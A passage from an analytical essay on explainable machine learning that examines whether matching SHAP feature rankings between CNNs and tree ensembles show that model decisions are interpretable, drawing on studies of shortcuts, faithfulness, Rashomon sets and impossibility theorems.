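| Probability of agreement if the decisions are not interpretable | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
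|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If agreement has a 0.6 chance of occurring even when the belief is false, seeing it raises our confidence from 0.50 to only 0.57. If that chance is 0.2, our confidence rises to 0.80. In the middle row, a mismatch would change our confidence more than a match does.

Arguing from agreement to interpretability requires a case like the one in the table's bottom row. Sharing data, labels, features and an explainer makes agreement more likely whether or not anyone can understand the decisions, which puts the comparison closer to the top row. The top row probably fits best when one feature dominates the labels, as the dementia rating did in Lin and Fukuyama's comparison.

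Adding more models trained on the same table may provide little extra evidence, because their agreements aren't independent. Once a CNN and XGBoost agree, a random forest will probably agree with them too. If it has a 95% chance of agreeing whether or not the decisions are interpretable, our belief that they are interpretable stays at 0.57, where the first agreement left it. Three independent agreements, each with a probability of 0.8 if the decisions are interpretable and 0.6 if they aren't, would raise that belief to 0.70.

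### When both models use a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is irrelevant to the task. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained CNNs to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the kind of data that other groups had used early in the pandemic. The images of infected patients mostly came from different sources than the other images, so anything that revealed an image's source helped to predict the label.

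The networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. The attributions often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that radiographers use to show the left or right side of the body.

A tree ensemble could learn the same shortcut, although DeGrave and colleagues did not train one. Suppose we have 500 scans from each of two hospitals that use different markers, and 450 of the patients are ill at the first hospital and 50 at the second. We turn the scans into a table that includes the marker style and a measurement of the lungs.

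Predicting illness from the marker alone is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients. If the lung measurement is right for only 750, both models will probably rank the marker first. At a third hospital, which uses the first hospital's markers and where 20% of patients are ill, the marker rule labels everyone as ill and is wrong 80% of the time. Comparing the two rankings would not reveal this problem, because both models learned from the same two hospitals.

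Shortcuts can also be much harder to spot than a marker. In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained CNNs to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks did better than chance. Knees presumably don't directly show what someone eats, so the networks must have used other information in the images, such as differences between clinics or groups of patients.

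A case involving medical records shows more directly that different kinds of model can learn the same misleading pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-based model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have denied them that care. A newer additive model, which adds up separate curves for individual features and some pairs, learned the same pattern.

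A doctor who saw "marker style" at the top of a ranking would at least become suspicious. But that suspicion comes from the feature's name and the doctor's knowledge, so one model's ranking would prompt it just as well as two that agree. A global ranking would not have exposed the mistake about asthma, because doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia and its place would have looked sensible. The mistake was in the direction of the effect, which a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value leaves out.

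### When both models use features that people cannot read

A person could at least recognise a shortcut, but models can also agree on patterns that predict the label well and mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

They started with ordinary photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and cats. They altered each photograph very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. A photograph might still look exactly like a dog to a person, but the network now classified it as a cat, so the researchers labelled it "cat". They labelled the whole training set this way, and most of the labels looked wrong to a person.

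They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that help distinguish cats from dogs, even though people can't see them. Networks with different architectures could learn these patterns too, which helps explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

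The experiment shows that several architectures can share a signal that people cannot recognise. It did not include tree ensembles, which may use different pixel patterns.

Later work suggests that the agreement had limits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of pattern with other training methods, including ones that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. The patterns were much less useful to networks trained in these ways than to networks trained to predict labels. The networks that agreed had different architectures but similar training objectives, so changing only the architecture was a weak test of independence.

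Tables can also contain predictive features that people can't easily judge for themselves. Many of the features in the heel-ultrasound study were statistics of texture at different scales. If a CNN and a tree ensemble both ranked one of these statistics first, their agreement would be evidence that it helps predict diabetes, but most doctors still couldn't estimate the statistic's value by looking at an ultrasound image.

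### What agreement does support

Agreement can still support a claim about the data. To identify that claim, we need to distinguish how much one model uses a feature from how much any good model would have to use it. If two columns are identical, a model may depend entirely on the first even though it could have predicted just as well from the second. The first column is then important to that model, but a different model could predict equally well without it.

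Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed a measure of this difference in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful*, from 2019. They begin with model reliance, which compares a model's error before and after a feature loses its connection to everything else:

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with the feature's values shuffled}}{\text{error of } f \text{ with the original values}}$$

Suppose a pump model has an error of 0.10, which rises to 0.25 when we shuffle the vibration readings among the pumps. Its reliance on vibration is 0.25 divided by 0.10, or 2.5. A model that doesn't use vibration has a reliance of 1.

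Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among models in the Rashomon set of one chosen model class. If the range for vibration is 1.8 to 3.0, every good model in the class uses vibration. If it is 1.0 to 3.0, at least one good model doesn't rely on vibration. Two identical columns would each have a range that starts at 1.0, but shuffling both together would worsen the predictions of every good model that relies on the information in them.

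A CNN and a tree ensemble give us only two points in such a range. If both rely heavily on vibration, the upper end is high, but the lower end could still be 1.0. To learn whether vibration is necessary, we would have to look for a good model that relies on it as little as possible.

Listing the complete Rashomon set is difficult for CNNs. *VAR* (Iin, 2025), a paper about visualising these sets, reports that researchers can now list the complete set for decision trees and generalised additive models, but have only incomplete samples for neural networks.

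The Rashomon set also changes with the data, so a range from one sample of pumps might not hold for another. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the Rashomon importance distribution. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Draw a new dataset by sampling cases from the original one, allowing repeats.
2. Find the models that perform well on the new dataset.
3. Calculate how important the feature is to each of these models, and record what share of the models falls below each level of importance.
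4. Repeat this for many new datasets and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of a feature's importance across good models and plausible samples of the data. If almost all of the distribution lies well above zero, the feature's importance probably isn't an artifact of one model or one sample.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, also from 2023, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues instead rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does so. Pairs on which the models disagree stay unranked. The result is a partial order, which may leave many features without a definite place.

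We can apply a lenient version of this rule to the first CNN and the tree ensemble in the pump example. They agree on eight of the ten pairs of features:

- Vibration ranks above everything else.
- Bearing temperature and hours since service both rank above flow rate and outlet pressure.
- The order of temperature and hours is undecided, as is the order of flow rate and pressure.

This is a better summary than "the top three features match" because it includes only comparisons on which both models agree. Including a third model could remove some of the eight pairs but not add any, so a consensus between two models will usually make the ranking look more certain than a consensus across the whole Rashomon set would.

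These methods mostly describe a dataset as a whole. For single cases, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes a reliability score. It takes k models that make the same prediction and averages the correlations between their SHAP values over all pairs of models:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}$$

Here ρᵢⱼ is the Spearman correlation between the SHAP values of models i and j for case x. The paper treats scores above 0.7 as high and below 0.5 as low. In one example, five models all predict that a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. XGBoost gives the most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gives the most to age. The score across all five models is 0.38, so the paper recommends sending the case to a person instead of reporting either explanation as the reason.

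The paper tested the score by calculating it from four models and checking whether a fifth agreed with them. The fifth agreed 89.2% of the time when the four agreed strongly, but only 34.1% of the time when the score was low. This is evidence that agreement among several models can predict another model's explanation.

The paper acknowledges that its thresholds were set on the same datasets used for the test, and that the score is a heuristic without statistical guarantees. The mix of models is another concern, because logistic regression was the only one that was not a tree ensemble. The paper's average correlations imply a mean score of about 0.66 when logistic regression is left out, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 when one of the tree ensembles is left out. Logistic regression agrees less with the tree ensembles than they do with each other, so the score is highest on average when the left-out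 model is least likely to agree with the rest.

Four tree ensembles could agree closely and produce a high score, but that score would be weak evidence of how a CNN would rank the features. A fairer method would be to train several CNNs and several tree ensembles, average only the correlations between the two types, and then test the score on a new model of each type.

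## Whether matching rankings show how the models decide

Even if neither chance nor shared data can explain why a CNN and a tree ensemble rank their features alike, the argument still needs premises 3 and 4. Premise 3, that each ranking shows what its model relies on, holds only in a weak sense that depends on the explanation method. Premise 4, that models relying on the same features decide in the same way, has simple counterexamples.

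### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that many researchers confuse the two. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

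People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to a model by looking at the explanation, because they would already need to understand the model. If a maintenance engineer approves of a ranking that puts vibration first, that is evidence only that the ranking is plausible.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the explanations that looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

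The same paper finds that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The first assumption is doubtful for feature rankings. In the earlier example with two identical columns, the two models always gave the same output, yet the interventional scores correctly showed that the models used different columns. The third assumption fails whenever features interact, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it.

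They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so there is always some input where it misleads. They would prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. By that standard, a single counterexample shows that a method can fail, but we still need to know how often it does.

### Four ways to test faithfulness

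The simplest test of a ranking is to replace features and measure how the output changes. Suppose a model gives a pump a failure risk of 0.80. Replacing the two top-ranked features with average values lowers the risk to 0.25, while keeping those two and replacing all the others lowers it to 0.75. The first drop, 0.55, measures comprehensiveness, and the second, 0.05, measures sufficiency. A large first drop and a small second one suggest that the ranking correctly identifies the features that matter most to the model for this pump. But the replacements may produce a combination of values that no real pump could have, and the test favors SHAP because SHAP computes its scores from similar replacements.

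Retraining avoids the unrealistic inputs. The researcher removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random features. Hooker and colleagues used this approach in their 2019 benchmark, ROAR. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random rankings. However, retraining tests a new model instead of the original one. If two columns are identical and the researcher removes the one that the original model used, the new model can use the other without losing accuracy.

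A third test replaces a CNN's learned weights with random numbers. A faithful explanation should change, because this erases what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 and found that Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method for images, highlighted outlines regardless of what the network had learned. A tree ensemble has no weights of this kind, but a researcher could retrain it on shuffled labels instead. Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

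The last option is to plant a known rule in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues started with real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and added up their values, plus some noise, to create an artificial response to a drug. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that drops many of its features, and checked how many of the 40 genes appeared near the top of its SHAP rankings. Both the interventional and conditional rankings placed more of these genes near the top than a random order would, and the conditional ranking placed the most there.

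Planting genes tests whether a ranking recovers the rule behind the labels, which may differ from the rule the model uses. For example, a Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. An explanation that also gives weight to the others will identify more of the planted genes but describe the Lasso less accurately. To test whether a ranking is faithful to the model, the researcher has to confirm that the model learned the planted rule, or write the model by hand.

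### Agreement and faithfulness are separate

Two rankings can agree or disagree whether or not they are faithful.

| Rankings | Faithful to the models? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Yes | Both models compute twice the vibration plus the temperature, on the same scale, and interventional SHAP puts vibration first for both |
| Agree | No | Conditional SHAP credits body mass index in two models that never received it |
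| Disagree | Yes | Two models use different copies of the same column, and interventional SHAP reports which copy each one uses |
| Disagree | No | KernelSHAP, run with too few samples on two copies of one CNN, gives two different rankings, both wrong |

The second row is based on a real result from Chen and colleagues, who trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but it had some importance in the conditional scores because it correlates with features the model uses. A second model trained on the same four features would probably have a similar score for body mass index, and the rankings would then agree about a feature that neither model takes as input.

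The researchers point out that conditional scores can expose a model that indirectly relies on a sensitive feature, such as race, after its developers have removed that column. But because these scores can credit a feature the model doesn't read, they would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs it does read.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a person can learn from attribution scores about how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, a person might want to know whether raising an applicant's income would increase the chance of a loan, or whether altering a watermark on an X-ray would change the diagnosis.

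Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output on the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

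The theorem also needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the background data lies nearby but outside the small range that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any way we like inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it.

Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Tree ensembles don't strictly satisfy it, because their outputs change in steps instead of slopes, but a similar construction works with steps.

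Now take any two ways the output might behave near the case, such as rising and falling. Someone looks at the scores and decides which behaviour the model has. Let sensitivity and specificity be the person's lowest chances of being right over all models with the one behaviour and all models with the other. Then:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better.

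A positive score for a feature doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the model's output. Suppose two models use only vibration, and we want to explain their outputs for a pump with a reading of 5. Half the background pumps have readings of 2 and half have readings of 8. Both models output 0.1 at 2, 0.3 at 8 and 0.5 at 5. Their average output over the background pumps is 0.2, so vibration gets a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in each. But as the reading goes from 5 to 6, the first model's output rises and the second model's output falls. The scores are still the same because they depend only on the outputs at readings of 2, 5 and 8.

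This worst-case result does not show that SHAP scores are uninformative for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, using CNNs for the images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and asked whether increasing a given feature would raise the output, and whether small changes in that feature make the output vary unusually strongly.

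For almost every dataset and both questions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its gradient or LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, every method was close to guessing, but the test was harsh because it tested single pixels, while the SHAP software had estimated the scores by blocking out groups of pixels. Single pixels may be the wrong unit, as in Lin and Fukuyama's comparison on handwritten digits.

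The theorem has exceptions. If the model is linear, the scores reveal how it responds. For any smooth model, the gradient reveals the response to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Researchers can also skip attribution and run the model many times with different values of the feature. In one example from the paper, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms.

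A weak version of premise 3 also holds. If a model ignores a feature, that feature's exact interventional score is zero. A nonzero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature on some input that combines values from the case and the background data, so the model uses every feature near the top of an exact interventional ranking. The ranking doesn't show how the output for any particular pump would respond to a change in one of those features.

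### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Researchers who study explanations with formal logic raise a different objection. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction and fixing any smaller subset of them does not. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set.

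Their main example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which we can picture as an alarm on a pump. The alarm sounds if a maintenance switch is off and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. When the switch is off and no sensor has tripped, the alarm is silent. It stays silent as long as all three sensors stay untripped, whatever the position of the switch. The three sensors together are therefore the only abductive explanation, and the switch is irrelevant.

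If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the SHAP score of the switch is 0.172 and that of each sensor is −0.120. The switch has the largest score, despite being irrelevant, because SHAP measures changes in the average output. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations, but in 3 of the 8 with the switch off, so learning that the switch is off doubles the chance of an alarm. Relevance and SHAP scores measure different things, so both descriptions of the switch are correct.

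Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the rule's 16 inputs. Across all 1,048,544 combinations of a rule and an input, this happens in about 10%, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in only 0.16%. These percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice, because most of the rules are arbitrary patterns that nobody would train a model to follow.

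*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that such cases exist for rules with any number of yes-or-no features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, added examples with more than two classes. They also proved that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the prediction. This should matter to users because someone who wants a different decision never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

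A newer example from Létoffé and colleagues is more troubling, because the only relevant feature gets a score of zero. Their model has two features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first is 0, it outputs 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. For the input (1, 1), changing the second feature has no effect, while changing the first moves the output to 1.5. But revealing the first feature's value raises the average output by 0.25 if it is revealed before the second feature's value and lowers it by 0.25 if it is revealed after. These effects cancel, so the first feature scores 0, while the second scores 0.25.

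These examples are about single cases, but the argument from agreement relies on global rankings, which average over many cases. Averaging helps with the zero score. Over the four possible inputs, the first feature has a mean absolute score of 0.25 and the second 0.5. Averaging helps less with the alarm. Over all 16 combinations, the switch has a mean absolute score of 0.19 and each sensor 0.09, but flipping any one of these four features changes the alarm in 6 of the 16 combinations. By that simple count the features are equally important, yet the switch ranks well ahead in the global ranking.

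### Corrected scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both attribute the problem to the value function, not the Shapley formula itself. The second introduces nuSHAP, a program that uses a different value function, which is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the alarm example, only groups that contain all three sensors have a value of 1, so each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch scores 0. With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

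In April 2026, Létoffé and colleagues used rank-biased overlap to compare nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's. With their settings, identical top-five lists score about 0.97.

| Model and dataset | Mean overlap with SHAP scores in signed order | Mean overlap with SHAP scores in absolute order |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, `clean1` | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Boosted trees, `coil0` | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Boosted trees, `dna` | 0.17 | 0.43 |
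| CNN, handwritten digits | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The column for absolute order is closer to how researchers build global rankings. The CNN's overlap is close to chance, since two random rankings of 784 pixels would have an average overlap of 0.002. Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, for a decision tree on the small iris dataset. The researchers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs and that major findings based on SHAP need reassessment.

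The comparison covers only 50 cases per table and 20 images, all explained one at a time, and it does not test whether global rankings differ as much. It also treats the corrected scores as the standard, although nuSHAP only approximates them. For a complex model, the program checks whether a group of features guarantees the prediction within a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could share those feature values and still get a different prediction. When an image has hundreds of pixels, the sample covers almost none of the possible inputs.

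This shortcut is reasonable because, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. No known method is fast in every case, and any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features must therefore be just as hard to compute. By sampling, nuSHAP explained a digit in 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it lost the strict guarantee that motivated the correction.

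The low overlap still counts against premise 3. "What the model relies on" could mean the features that move its average output or the features that guarantee its decision, and for these boosted trees and this CNN the two lists are very different.

### How defenders reply

Chen and colleagues, who include two of SHAP's creators, argue that the right value function depends on the question. Interventional scores suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, and the paper recommends them for most explanations of models. Conditional scores suit a biologist who wants to learn about the genes rather than the Lasso model.

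They support the first half of this advice with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP score and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The result was almost bound to come out this way, because the model was a logistic regression. In such a model, the interventional score of feature i in log-odds is:

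$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Here βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. Setting the feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly this amount, so the interventional ranking lists the most effective changes first.

This reply answers the complaint about body mass index but not the alarm example, where the features are independent and the interventional and conditional scores are therefore the same. For that example, a defender has to say that SHAP was never meant to identify which features guarantee a decision. That is reasonable, but a defender who says it accepts much of an older objection. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that, except in narrow settings, the game behind the scores does not match the uses people propose for them.

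Other defenders are more pragmatic. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* compares SHAP to a toaster, which can give someone an electric shock but is still worth having. Its author has usually found that different explanation methods give a coherent picture of the same model. He or she also shows that SHAP values reproduce the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one, but admits that interactions make the values harder to interpret.

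That last admission matters because linear and additive models are already fairly easy to read. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) makes this complaint about the whole field, arguing that the guarantees hold in simple settings but become too weak to be useful for deep networks with many features.

### Stability belongs to the model and the method together

Some researchers use a third property, stability, as a sign that an explanation can be trusted. Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers can't call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three CNNs to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. For each network, they measured the overlap between the regions its explanations highlighted before a final phase of training and those highlighted after it. They used only the 2,430 test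 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to highlight regions of an image, but they weight the gradients differently. The most stable explanations come from InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and from DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. The paper calls this a complete reversal, which is an overstatement because ResNet50V2 comes last both times. The choice of method makes a larger difference for COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 to 0.404.

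If the stability of one network's explanations depends on the explanation method, as the study suggests, then agreement between a CNN and a tree ensemble probably does too. This is another reason to repeat the comparison with a second method. However, the study did not include SHAP or tree ensembles, and stable explanations are not necessarily faithful to the model. An edge detector, for example, would give perfectly stable explanations because it ignores the model.

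### The same scores from different decisions

Premise 4 would still need a defense even if the rankings were perfectly faithful. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. One model outputs their product, x1·x2, and the other outputs their average, (x1 + x2)/2.

In the product model, the average output stays at 0 when only one feature is known, because the other is equally likely to make the output 1 or −1. The whole output is therefore attributed to whichever feature becomes known second, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of x1·x2/2. In the average model, each feature contributes half its own value, whatever the other one is.

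| x1 | x2 | Product model: output | Product model: SHAP values | Average model: output | Average model: SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Every SHAP value in the table is 0.5 or −0.5, so both features have a mean absolute value of 0.5 in both models. The models' global scores are therefore identical by every measure of overlap. But at (−1, −1), the product model outputs 1 and the average model outputs −1.

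Suppose x1 is a pump's vibration (high or low), x2 is its temperature (high or low), and the output is its predicted risk. The average model rates a cool, steady pump as the safest kind, while the product model rates it as risky as a hot pump that shakes. An engineer who understood the average model and relied on the matching scores to understand the product model would be wrong about every cool, steady pump.

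This case does not depend on the earlier objections to SHAP. The scores are exact, and the interventional and conditional values are the same because the features are independent. Both models use both features equally. Identical global scores therefore do not determine the decision rule, and premise 4 fails.

Where data is plentiful, a CNN and a tree ensemble trained on the same labels won't differ greatly if both are accurate. But then their accuracy makes them alike, and the rankings add no further evidence. Accuracy also leaves room for differences, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, and their global rankings don't show which ones.

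Much of the information loss comes from averaging the absolute values of the scores. For each pump, the signed scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. Two models with the same average output and the same signed scores for every pump must therefore give every pump the same output. Matching global rankings don't guarantee this, because a global ranking discards the signed scores for each pump.

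### What interaction values and dependence plots recover

SHAP interaction values separate the part of a score that a feature earns alone from the part it earns jointly with another feature. With two features, the joint part is:

$$\Phi_{12}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Each feature gets this amount, and the rest of its SHAP value is its main effect. At (−1, −1), the product model has an interaction value of 0.5 for each feature and no main effects, while the average model has a main effect of −0.5 for each feature and no interaction. Interaction values therefore distinguish two models that the global scores could not.

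Shapley residuals similarly measure what is lost when a model is described by a list of separate scores. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains that, with interventional scores, the residuals capture interactions such as the last term of x1 + x2 + x1·x2. With conditional scores, they capture the effect of dependence between the features.

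But averaging causes the same problem for interaction values as for ordinary scores. The models x1·x2 and −x1·x2 have the same mean absolute interaction values and always give opposite outputs. Pairwise values can also misrepresent interactions among three or more features. Suppose a model outputs x1·x2·x3, where the features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Knowing only one or two of the features leaves the average output at zero. But at (1, 1, 1), each feature has an interaction value of 1/4 with each of the others and a main effect of −1/6. Someone reading these values would see pairwise effects and negative main effects that the model doesn't have.

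The number of pairs is another obstacle. Five pump features form only 10 pairs, but the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit form 306,936.

A dependence plot shows each case as a separate dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For the average model, all the dots lie at −0.5 when x1 is −1 and at 0.5 when x1 is 1, so the effect has a clear direction. For the product model, dots appear at both −0.5 and 0.5 for each value of x1. This vertical spread is a sign of an interaction. Colouring the dots by x2 separates them perfectly, and because the model has only two features, the coloured plot shows its whole rule.

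When three features interact, colouring the dots by one other feature isn't enough to explain their heights. In the model x1·x2·x3, each value of x1 has dots at 1/3 and −1/3, with both colours at each height. A partial dependence plot, which shows only the average output at each value of a feature, would be a flat line both for this model and for the product of two features.

These plots also show only the cases in the data. If the company has no records of cool, steady pumps, neither plot has a dot for them, even though those are the pumps for which the product and average models give opposite outputs.

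## What a person needs in order to understand a decision

According to Premise 5, people can understand a decision based on the shared features, either because the features are familiar or because people already understand the tree ensemble. Nobody can test this with models and data alone, because it is a claim about people. Whether it is true depends on what "understand" means.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

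The strictest meaning of "interpretable" comes from Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. An engineer can do this with a decision tree of four or five tests. Size matters more than model type, so a tiny neural network can be simulatable when a very deep tree is not.

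Later authors often use the word more loosely, for any model whose output a person can predict. Hase and Bansal (2020) describe two tests of this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. An engineer who has watched a pump model for a year might pass both tests without knowing any of its weights.

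A third meaning of understanding a decision is being able to spot the model's errors, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as the model. An engineer may correctly predict that the model will flag every cool, steady pump, but can't tell that the model is wrong without knowing that such pumps are safe.

In the weakest sense, a person understands a decision if the reason given for it seems plausible. An engineer can find "high vibration" a plausible reason for a pump's rating without knowing how the model would rate the next pump.

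A ranking full of familiar feature names directly shows only that the CNN's decisions look plausible. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that a person can also predict those decisions or find their errors.

### An evaluation without people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). At the application-grounded level, the intended users do their real work. A water company might give its engineers explanations for some pumps but not for others, then count the failures they prevent. At the human-grounded level, people do a simplified task such as forward simulation, so the researcher can recruit students or members of the public. The functionally-grounded level involves no people, and the researcher instead calculates a property, such as the depth of a tree, as a stand-in for interpretability.

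Comparing rankings is a functionally grounded evaluation that uses overlap as a proxy for human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation mainly for properties that experiments with people have already linked to understanding. Tree depth arguably qualifies, but the case for overlap is much weaker. Chen and Fan, Lin and Fukuyama, and the other researchers who compared networks with tree models did not check whether people predict a network's decisions better when its ranking is closer to the trees' ranking.

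Some researchers now use a language model in place of the person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make predictions without relying on the explanations, so their correct predictions are weak evidence that an explanation would help an engineer.

### Whether people understand the tree ensemble

If people understood the tree ensemble, its agreement with the CNN might help them gain some understanding of the CNN. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a medical review, gives small decision trees as an example of models whose structure a person can inspect directly. But the mortality model by Lundberg and colleagues has 6,765 trees, and no single tree determines its output.

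Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how much harder explanation becomes when trees are combined. They treat a model as computationally interpretable if an algorithm can explain its decisions quickly, which they distinguish from human understanding. The table shows their results for five questions about a single yes-or-no decision. "Fast" means that the running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

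| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that could flip it? | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix these features, what share of the possible inputs keep the decision? | Fast | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's SHAP value? | Fast | #P-hard |

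All five questions remain hard even when the size of each tree has a fixed limit. Fixing the number of trees helps more, because every question except the third then becomes fast to answer. The running time can still grow as mᵏ, where m is the number of leaves per tree and k is the number of trees. Three trees with 16 leaves each give at most 4,096 combinations of leaves to check. For the mortality model, whose trees can also have up to 16 leaves, the formula gives a number with more than 8,000 digits.

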